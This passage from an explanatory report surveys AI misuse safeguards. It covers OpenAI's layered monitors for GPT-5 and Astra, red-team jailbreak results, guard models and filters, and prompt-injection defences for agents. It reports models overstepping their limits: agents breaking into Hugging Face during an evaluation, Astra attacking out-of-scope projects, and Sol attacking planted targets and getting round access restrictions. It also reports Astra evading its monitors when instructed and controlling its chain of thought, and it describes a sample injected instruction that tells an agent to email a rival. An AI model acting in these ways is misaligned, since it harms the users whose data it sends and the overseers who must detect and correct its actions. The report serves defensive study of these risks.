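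Account enforcement can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. Automated systems and biological-threat experts look for users who are trying to create a weapon. OpenAI bans these users, tries to identify anyone who uses several accounts, and may report extreme cases to law enforcement. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can block one person instead of a whole application.

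Trusted access gives vetted life-science customers detailed answers on dual-use topics, though never on weaponization. This lets OpenAI keep the public limits strict without shutting these customers out, but it doesn't catch misuse.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-5

OpenAI published separate figures for the trained model and for each tier of the monitor. Recall is the share of target content that a classifier finds.

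| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Prompts from red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 92.1% safe (o3: 82.9%) |
| Trained model | Adversarial prompts resembling real traffic | 95.7% safe (o3: 89.9%) |
| Topic classifier | Telling biology from other subjects | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Telling dangerous biology from other biology | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

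OpenAI tuned both tiers for high recall, accepting more false alarms. It also deliberately made the reasoning monitor's test hard, using borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor probably catches more than 83.8% of ordinary attempts. The precision figures are a poor guide to daily use, where harmful requests are far rarer.

Multiplying these numbers would give an unreliable estimate of how often unsafe answers reach users, because the figures come from different test sets and a prompt that misleads the model may also mislead the monitor. OpenAI doesn't make this calculation. If the tiers' misses were independent, the monitor would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of dangerous answers. The model gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the red-teamers' prompts, so about 1.5% of those prompts (0.079 × 0.196) would produce an unsafe answer that reached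 the user. A better measure is the monitor's recall on unsafe answers the model has already given, which two of the red-teaming campaigns roughly provide.

### What testers of GPT-5 found

In one campaign, 19 people with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 Thinking through the API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information specific enough to be of practical use to a weapon-maker, and that the monitor would have blocked all three.

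Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran a larger campaign through its public arena. Participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of about 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and examined ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors.

The monitor caught all 58 real cases, which is much better than 83.8%, but this doesn't rule out a small miss rate. A monitor that missed 5% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of catching all 58. The cases also weren't independent, since those in the same group used similar methods.

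Testers with more time or access found weaknesses in the combined system. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours on it and found a potential attack that got past the monitor, although the quality of the answers fell substantially. AISI had access to prototype safeguards, the biology policy and the monitor models' chains of thought. It found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's training without making its answers worse, including one that got past every layer. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the results. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

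That argument is reasonable for the person who discovers a jailbreak. The system blocked Gray Swan's participants about once every four messages. If each message had an independent one-in-four chance of a block, only 5.6% of attackers (0.75¹⁰) would get through ten messages without one. But someone who receives a finished jailbreak can use it from a new account with no history of blocks. Bans therefore do more to prevent discovery than reuse. To limit reuse, OpenAI also depends on its bug bounty and fast repairs.

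The trained model and the monitor have test results, but OpenAI gives no detection rate for account enforcement. The effect of enforcement on a determined attacker is inferred from the threat model.

### How capability levels decide the safeguards

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The two main levels are High and Critical, which OpenAI defines roughly as follows for the first two fields.

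| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets |
| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |

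A model at the High level needs safeguards against severe misuse before release. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and the framework requires safeguards for a model with its abilities even while only OpenAI's staff use it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a detailed report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The public sees only a summary of the report.

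OpenAI based the Critical rating partly on trials in which its security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also defeated an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

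Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may differ because the testers chose different targets or defined "hardened" differently. They support a precautionary Critical rating for Astra, but leave some doubt about how far above the threshold it is.

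The rating affected which safeguards OpenAI used. On September 22, 2026, it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High in cybersecurity. It gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors instead of the stronger set it had built for Astra. In a test on recently disclosed flaws, Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time and Luna never did, compared with 31.5% for Astra.

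OpenAI encrypted the stored Astra model, tightened access to it and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and the monitors can call in security staff to interrupt that work. Work that didn't meet the new requirements had to stop until it did.

Some of these controls followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the attack. This implies that those safeguards weren't fully active during the evaluation.

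### The layers around Astra

OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers and account checks to "decorrelate" the safeguards, or make them less likely to fail on the same requests. This is a sensible aim, but a description of the training process doesn't show how often the safeguards fail together.

The trained model is stricter about biology than GPT-5.6 Sol. It responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use requests, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. These tests measured the model without its external safeguards.

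The two-tier monitor now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. Its first tier combines activation classifiers (OpenAI's version of activation probes) with an updated version of the older topic classifiers. If any of them flags a text, the text goes to the second tier. If two classifiers each missed 4% of relevant texts independently, both would miss only 0.16%. That share would be higher if they tended to miss the same texts. Anthropic's probe and classifier complemented each other well, but OpenAI's classifiers may not.

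The second tier is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that OpenAI has released for other developers. It assigns each answer to a category in the written policy and blocks answers that are too risky. OpenAI tested the two tiers together on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators, and synthetic examples. This tested the monitor end to end, but not the whole set of safeguards.

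For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also monitor for signs that Astra is about to write something harmful. They pause the stream while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the answer continues. A false alarm at this stage briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it, so the classifiers can be sensitive.

OpenAI relies more on account enforcement for cybersecurity, because an attacker can divide an operation into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI can add monitoring, restrict an account's access to advanced abilities, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. For accounts it considers high-risk, it also switches Astra to its stricter refusal setting and gives the monitors more context. The company acknowledges that account enforcement is a "coarse tool"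 because it can affect legitimate security work.

### Testing the whole system

OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards together by attacking them with automated red-teamers that could read the chain of thought and the internal policies. In one part of this work, just running Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours. The red-teamers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added fixes. Jailbreaks that testers had reported earlier no longer led to working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark.

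Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system, and could see which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI judged severity by how much forbidden help an attack unlocked and how much of the model's ability remained, so the testers may still have obtained some forbidden answers.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The 82.9% refusal rate is well below the 99.8% that OpenAI reports for severe requests, but the prompts and judging rules differ, and some of the answers that SecureBio didn't count as refusals may have been fairly safe. The comparison shows how much a developer's own choice of test can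 affect how strong a safeguard appears.

None of these tests measured the effect of account bans over the weeks or months of probing that OpenAI expects. The evidence is strongest for the model and the real-time monitor and weakest for account bans, the slowest layer to act.

### What vetted users get

The public version of Astra helps programmers find and fix flaws but refuses more advanced work. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, it won't write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw by using it. Defenders often need such code to decide which flaws to fix first, so OpenAI offers vetted users looser safeguards through Daybreak Blue, part of its trusted access programme for cybersecurity.

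Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, in which security staff attack systems with permission, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue users could complete all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. But Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests for these users. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the programme loosens some limits without removing the rest.

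Vetted accounts are also worth stealing because they give much more access than public ones. OpenAI verifies applicants and gives individual members only standard access unless they turn on its Advanced Account Security. The company keeps monitoring vetted users because a thief or a dishonest employee could have valid credentials. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced abilities to a group of testers first and then extend access through Daybreak Blue.

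The biology programme is for vetted organisations. OpenAI examines each organisation's intended use and its ability to supervise the work, then grants access to a limited range of dual-use answers.

### Why Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor

The safeguards above mostly deal with people who misuse Astra. OpenAI also runs a monitor for misalignment, which here means harmful actions the user didn't ask for. It reads Astra's chain of thought, its actions and the conversation, and it covers nearly all public use of Astra with tools. The monitor runs while Astra works, so Astra can do something harmful before the monitor intervenes.

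To find out how informative the chain of thought is, OpenAI had a second model answer questions about what Astra had done. The score combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases the monitor identifies, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases it clears:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that identifies 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because its true negative rate is zero.

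Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, both when the monitor saw only the chain of thought and when it also saw the actions. This is mainly because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra writes more, most of the gap disappears. Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only the actions, although OpenAI thinks some of that advantage comes from flaws in the tests.

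Astra also has more control over its chain of thought. When OpenAI asked models to follow a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time in chains of 750–1,250 tokens. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol followed it 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. OpenAI is fairly confident that it hadn't directly rewarded or penalised the reasoning to any significant extent, and it is still looking for the cause of the difference.

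Astra also needs less written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI estimated that, without any chain of thought, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol can solve problems that take 3.6 minutes. The 31-minute estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training.

OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the long reasoning that harder tasks require, so the risk may be largely limited to harm that needs little written reasoning.

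These findings weaken any safety argument that counts chain-of-thought monitoring as a full, independent layer. If a model takes harmful actions at rate m and the monitor misses a share d of them, the rate of undetected harm is m × d. If better training halves m but less informative reasoning doubles d, that rate stays the same. The values of m and d also aren't independent, because the same model chooses the action and writes the text that the monitor reads.

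The monitor can still catch plainly destructive actions and careless overreach, which the model has no reason to hide. The decline also matters less for the biology and cyber misuse monitor, which checks messages and activations. An attacker can only get a forbidden answer if it appears in the conversation, where the monitor can read it.

### OpenAI's case for relying on alignment first

OpenAI replies that the main protection is the model's own alignment, meaning its tendency to stay within the limits that users and developers set. The company says, "There is no substitute for this." It values monitoring mainly as a way to learn how models misbehave, and also as an additional layer of protection when something goes wrong.

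Its best evidence comes from tests of Astra's behavior. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard cybersecurity tasks and planted a tempting target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction 64% of the time, compared with 19% for Astra.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence is weaker because the monitor that counted the violations relied on the models' chain of thought. If it had caught 90% of Sol's violations but only 45% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra, which is almost no improvement. Nothing OpenAI reports suggests that detection fell that far, but some of the apparent improvement could be due to the monitor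 catching a smaller share of Astra's violations.

Outside tests give further reasons for caution. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects that weren't part of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI doesn't yet know how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was simulated affected its behaviour. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way.

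On September 9, OpenAI revised its account of these tests to emphasise that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. It had said at launch that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. If later models become harder to monitor at a similar rate, OpenAI expects to have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't specify a number for that limit. One alternative it is studying is monitoring activations, which it already does for misuse but not yet as a replacement for reading Astra's reasoning.

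## Guard models released for other developers to use

A company that builds its product on someone else's model usually can't retrain that model or attach a probe to it, so it has to enforce its own rules with an external filter. It can start from a published guard model.

Suppose an online marketplace for second-hand goods offers sellers an assistant that writes their listings. After several fires, the marketplace decides the assistant must not help anyone sell used e-bike batteries. Such sales may be legal, so the developer of a general-purpose model probably hasn't trained it for this rule.

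### Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard

Meta trained its Llama Guard models on a standard list of harms. *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the model card for the fourth version, lists 14 categories. Thirteen are based on a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and range from violent crime to election misinformation. The fourteenth covers abuse of tools that run code. A developer gives the model the category list and the conversation, and the model judges the last message. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

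OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks text against a policy written by the developer instead of a built-in list of rules. The developer puts the policy in the system prompt and the text to check in the user's message. The model writes a chain of thought about how the policy applies, then answers in the format the policy requests, such as 0 or 1, or a rule number with a short explanation. This resembles the policy reasoning that OpenAI trains through deliberative alignment, except that the rules stay in the prompt.

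| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2025 | October 2025 |
| Parameters | 12 billion | 117 billion (5.1 billion active) or 21 billion (3.6 billion active) |
| Input | Text, with or without images | Text and a written policy |
| Output | Verdict and category codes | Chain of thought, then an answer in the developer's format |
| Hardware | One graphics card | One high-end card (H100), or one with 16 GB of memory for the smaller model |
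| Licence | Llama 4 Community License | Apache 2.0 |

Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token, so the larger gpt-oss-safeguard needs a lot of memory but less computation than its total size suggests. The sizes come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the release date of Llama Guard 4 from NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, and the 16 GB figure from TechInformed. The menu on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page still listed Llama Guard 4 in August 2026. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra uses a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, so that design is still in use.

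Apache 2.0 is a permissive open-source licence. Meta's licence has more conditions. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission, and products that contain the model must display "Built with Llama". If a developer trains a new classifier on Llama Guard's verdicts and distributes it, the classifier's name must begin with "Llama".

On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of harmful answers in English and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones. Averaged over seven other languages, it catches 43% and wrongly flags 3%. The English figures give each category of harm equal weight, so they don't predict the error rate on a product where most harm is of one kind.

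OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses a stricter measure, in which the model receives several policies at once and must judge the text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeds 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the model OpenAI uses internally. A model can score low on this measure and still be accurate on each policy. If it judged the text correctly under each of ten policies 93% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰).

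### When the rule changes

For gpt-oss-safeguard, the marketplace writes a policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and examples close to the line. The battery policy might read:

> Return 1 if the text helps someone advertise a used e-bike battery, alone or fitted to a bike. Return 0 for new batteries in sealed packaging and for advice on storage or recycling.
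>
> "Commuter e-bike, original battery, 3 years old" is a 1. "Where can I recycle my old battery?" is a 0.

A month later, repair shops start certifying used batteries, and the marketplace decides to allow any listing that includes a certificate number. It adds one sentence and one example to the policy, tests the new version on some old listings, and puts it into use the same day.

A classifier with fixed categories needs new training data when a rule changes. The marketplace has to collect or generate battery listings with and without certificates, label them, fine-tune Llama Guard, and check that the model still detects the violations it detected before. The marketplace also has to relabel old training examples that label certified batteries as violations, because those labels follow the old rule.

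The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because the category list is part of Llama Guard's prompt. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers they can rewrite the descriptions or create their own categories. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on the first version, tested this with OpenAI's moderation categories, which the model hadn't been trained on. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's own moderation service, and better once the prompt included examples. But those categories, such as hate and violence, were close to the ones in its training, and a rule about batteries would be much further from them.

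OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Collecting those labels may be worthwhile for a rule that rarely changes and covers a serious risk. The marketplace has a new rule and no labels, so it is better off using gpt-oss-safeguard with a written policy.

### How well models apply a policy they haven't seen

Editing a policy's text helps only if the model follows the new version. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested several guard models on DynaBench, a set of conversations with rules written for each case. Qwen3Guard, an Alibaba guard model with fixed categories, found 2% of the violations, while DynaGuard, which was trained to read policies, found 69%. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged no conversations, so it seems to have kept applying its fixed categories of harm, which didn't cover most of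 these violations.

The DynaGuard team also created DynaBench, which may have helped its model. DynaGuard leads there by 80% to 72% over the 4-billion-parameter model from Feng and colleagues. On that team's test set, the 4-billion-parameter model is right 89% of the time and the larger DynaGuard 64%. Each model does better on its own team's data, so a developer with a different kind of policy can't rely on either result.

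Feng's team started from Qwen3Guard and trained it to read policies using what they call counterfactuals. In one kind, the conversation stays the same but the rule changes, and so does the correct verdict. The same battery listing would appear once under the old rule as a violation and once under the new rule as allowed. A model that ignored the policy would get at least one of the two wrong.

Exceptions like the certificate rule are especially hard. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of about 20 rules on average. The model had to name every rule the conversation broke and no others. GPT-5.5, the best model, did so in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent and in 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions. The figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies in an invented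 vocabulary, so that models could not rely on ordinary ideas of harm.

The marketplace has an easier task because it needs a yes or no under one short policy written in ordinary words. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra. Still, the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% suggests that a developer should test each new exception separately instead of assuming that the model will apply it.

OpenAI's guide gives similar advice. A policy of 400–600 tokens seems to work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Words such as "usually" cause mistakes, and adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly. Where rules can conflict, the policy should specify which one takes priority.

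OpenAI warns that the chain of thought explaining a verdict can contain invented content that doesn't match the policy, so a moderator can't treat it as proof of why the model reached that verdict.

A model that reads hostile text can also be misled by it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system prompt forbade a certain phrase and the user tried to get the model to write it anyway. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the general-purpose models they came from. OpenAI ran this test to see how the models would behave as chatbots, a use it advises against. But a filter also receives untrusted text in the user message, so someone who wants a listing approved could try a similar attack.

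### What reasoning costs in a filter

A filter that reasons must write its chain of thought before giving a verdict. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard slow and compute-intensive for checking everything on a platform. With its internal version, the company uses small classifiers to select what to check, and sometimes shows users the content before the check finishes. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches.

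*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much of this delay a filter can avoid. It started from GuardReasoner, an open guard model that writes about 265 tokens of reasoning before judging whether the request is harmful, whether the guarded model refused, and whether the answer is harmful.

RealGuard replaces the written reasoning with latent reasoning. After reading the conversation, the model uses its internal state as the next input instead of turning it into a word. It repeats this step until the estimated probability that it has finished passes a threshold, usually after two or three rounds. The team trained it in stages, replacing the written reasoning for one question at a time. If someone wants an explanation later, a separate small model writes one from the conversation and the saved states, which takes another 218–245 milliseconds.

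The accuracy measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is high only if both precision and recall are high. A filter with a recall of 90% and a precision of 50% has an F1 score of 64%. The table gives the average F1 score over the three questions, on nine public test sets.

| Model | F1 score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion parameters | 81.7% | 425 ms |
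| RealGuard, 1 billion | 82.9% | 27 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 3 billion | 82.5% | 622 ms |
| RealGuard, 3 billion | 84.3% | 49 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 84.0% | 792 ms |
| RealGuard, 8 billion | 84.9% | 57 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion, no reasoning | 84.5% | 54 ms |

RealGuard is 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate at every size. In a product that checks both the prompt and the finished answer, the largest GuardReasoner would add about 1.6 seconds of delay and the largest RealGuard about 0.1 seconds.

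Qwen3Guard, in the last row, reaches nearly the same accuracy in the same time without any reasoning, which means much of RealGuard's advantage comes from comparing it with a slow model. On these test sets, reasoning seems to add little beyond what good training data can provide.

All of these models answer fixed questions. Reasoning should help more when the rule is new to the model, as it is for the marketplace, but the study didn't test that. It therefore doesn't show that latent reasoning could speed up a filter like gpt-oss-safeguard without making it worse at following a policy.

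### Filters that run without a graphics card

At the other extreme are filters that hardly understand the text at all. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tested several that run on an ordinary processor. They count words or short runs of letters, and give more weight to those that are rare elsewhere:

weight = (count in this prompt) × log(number of prompts / number of prompts containing the term)

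The filters also use eight simple features, such as the prompt's length and its share of capital letters. One of the filters, LightGBM, combines all these inputs using many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

LightGBM scored an F1 of 96.8% on test prompts from the same nine collections as the training prompts. Gemma-2B, a small Google language model that the team fine-tuned for the task, scored 97.4%. LightGBM would cost an estimated $2.77 per million requests, about a fifth of Gemma-2B's $13.54. An even simpler filter scored 96.4% at an estimated $0.17 per million requests. These estimates are rough because the team timed each filter on a more powerful machine than the one it priced, and assumed that a graphics card handles one request at a time, although it could process several together.

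The team then trained the filters on four collections and tested them on the other five.

| Filter | Attacks caught, familiar collections | Attacks caught, unfamiliar collections | Harmless prompts flagged, unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 96% | 26% | about 3 of 100 |
| Gemma-2B | 97% | 67% | about 20 of 100 |
| Mamba-130M | 96% | 98% | about 40 of 100 |

Classifiers based on word counts failed on the new attacks because the attacks used different words. A term that never appeared in training has no weight, so a prompt full of such terms looks harmless to the classifier.

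Mamba-130M, a small neural network, flagged about 40% of the harmless prompts in the unfamiliar set, so a product couldn't use it at that setting. That figure, shown in the last column, is worked out from the published precision and recall, and it is imprecise because the test had only 100 harmless prompts. Mamba still had an F1 of 98.1% because 97% of the unfamiliar prompts were attacks. A filter that flagged everything would score 98.5%.

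The ranking changed again when the team disguised familiar attacks with misspellings and invisible characters. LightGBM still scored 94.8%, while Gemma-2B fell to 68.7%.

On unfamiliar data, a cascade that ran LightGBM before Mamba scored 57.3%, far below Mamba alone. LightGBM classified 72% of the attacks as harmless with high confidence, so those never reached Mamba. A cascade works only if its first stage gives uncertain scores to the cases it gets wrong. Adding a list of fixed text patterns ahead of LightGBM also lowered its score on familiar data, from 96.8% to 90.9%.

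For the marketplace, a processor-only filter could work well for finding listings that mention batteries, because sellers who want buyers have to use recognisable words. A slower model could then apply the rule to those listings.

### What a framework adds around a guard model

A guard model returns a verdict, and other software has to control when the model runs and what happens with the result. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a framework for writing these controls around any language model. It can filter prompts and answers, sort requests by intent, retrieve documents, and check whether an answer agrees with them. Similar frameworks for agents, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, also check what the model does.

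In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) divide this work into four decisions: whether to admit a request, how to route it, whether there is enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the answer. If the marketplace's assistant received a question about battery storage, their system, SafeShield, would admit it, route it as a safety question, look up the fire-safety page, and check the finished answer against that page. SafeShield makes these decisions with existing tools and records the reason for each, so a moderator can see which step blocked a listing and which rule it applied.

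In October 2026 the team compared SafeShield with NeMo Guardrails on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Both systems guarded the same small model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

| System | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.0% | 98.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 100% |
| SafeShield | 88.0% | 89.5% |

Surprisingly, NeMo Guardrails blocked fewer harmful prompts than the model did by itself. This is probably because of the configuration, which SafeShield's own developers chose, so the result is little evidence of how NeMo performs when a specialist sets it up. It does show that adding a framework can make a product less safe, so developers should always test the model alone too.

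In a test on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SafeShield blocked 38 more harmful prompts than the model alone, but also 18 more harmless ones. At the same rates, in traffic where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of these additional blocks would be correct.

The team also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes. Of 400 harmful requests from a public test set, 1 succeeded against the full system, 27 succeeded without the input check, and 66 succeeded without either check. Removing only the output check did not change the result, because the input check had already stopped almost everything.

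Another experiment kept every check but stopped the results from reaching the next step. When the release check no longer had access to the documents behind an answer, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mostly because it blocked good answers. So by passing results between steps, a framework adds something that a guard model alone can't, although these experiments used only one small model and a few hundred prompts each.

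### Whether one guard model can replace another

Guard models read text and return a verdict, but the software alone makes it difficult to swap one for another. Mozilla.ai offers a common interface for many guard models, though its *Llama Guard* page explains that the interface deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4 because that model needs different software for images. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard* page calls for a written policy, which a developer switching from Llama Guard may not have.

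The models also use different definitions of harm. One of Llama Guard's categories is specialised financial, medical or legal advice. If a bank replaced another filter with Llama Guard, its assistant's financial advice could be blocked unless the bank removed that category from the prompt. Meta publishes no comparison with rival models, arguing that they typically follow different policies. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system that looks up written policies and reports that it is 10% more accurate than Llama Guard 4 across eight test sets. But the paper also lists answers that are labelled safe in the test sets and that, in its interpretation, violate MLCommons' definitions. A low score may therefore only mean that the filter correctly applied rules different from those used to label the test set.

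A guard model's setting matters as much as the choice of model. Qwen3Guard has a middle label for controversial content, which a developer can count as safe or unsafe. For the version with 8 billion parameters, counting it as safe raises the F1 score on requests from 76.5% to 83.7% but lowers the score on answers from 81.3% to 79.1%. The best setting therefore depends on whether the filter checks requests or answers.

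Thresholds don't transfer between models either. A score is calibrated if, among all the texts that score 0.9, 90% really are harmful. But this holds only for the mix of traffic used to calibrate it. In the study of processor-only filters, 55% of the familiar prompts were attacks. If π is the share of harmful requests in the calibration data and π′ the share in the product, the odds of harm become

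new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in the product, the new odds are 9 × 0.001 / 1.22, or about 0.0074, which is a probability of 0.7%. This assumes that the harmful and harmless requests are otherwise the same kind as before. If they aren't, the developer can't correct the score with a formula.

The marketplace therefore has to set the threshold on its own traffic. It can run the filter on live listings without blocking any, have people check a sample of the flagged ones, and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. Confirming a low false positive rate takes more data than the public tests contain. If a filter flags none of n harmless requests, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. NeMo's perfect score on 200 harmless prompts is compatible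 with a true rate as high as 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, the marketplace would need about 6,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

Missed violations are harder to measure because very few listings in a random sample will be for used batteries. The marketplace has to search for such listings or write its own test examples, and repeat the test whenever it changes the policy or the guard model.

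## LlamaFirewall and the protection of AI agents

An AI agent that reads web pages or emails and then acts through tools can do harm after reading text that no content rule forbids. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the minutes of a meeting and send a report to the client named in them, but someone else has added a line telling the agent to send the report to a rival firm as well. A filter that looks for weapons or malware is unlikely to flag that line, because emailing a report is an ordinary task.

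In a prompt injection, text the agent reads contains instructions its user never gave. The model receives the user's request and that text as one stream of tokens. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, there is no known reliable way to make the model follow instructions in one part of the stream and treat another part only as data.

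*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authorization rather than content. The second email would be fine if the user had asked for it. Several layers from earlier sections are therefore less useful here. Misuse classifiers detect harmful requests, and this one isn't harmful in itself. Closing the account would punish the victim, and checking the final answer comes too late because the agent has already sent the email. Protecting an agent requires layers that check whether an action serves the user's request, or where an instruction came from.

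### The three parts of LlamaFirewall

Meta released LlamaFirewall as open-source software in April 2025 and also runs it in production. Developers can combine its checks as they like. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them.

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier, with 86 million or 22 million parameters, that checks user messages and tool outputs for the explicit wording typical of jailbreaks. The first PromptGuard was meant to detect any attempt to redirect an agent. But whether an instruction is unwelcome depends on what the user asked for, and the classifier didn't have that information, so it flagged too much harmless text. Meta therefore gave the second version a narrower task. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless English prompts, the larger model catches 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 21.2% for the first version. AUROC again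 fails to reflect the improvement, as it is slightly lower for the second version (0.98 against 0.987).

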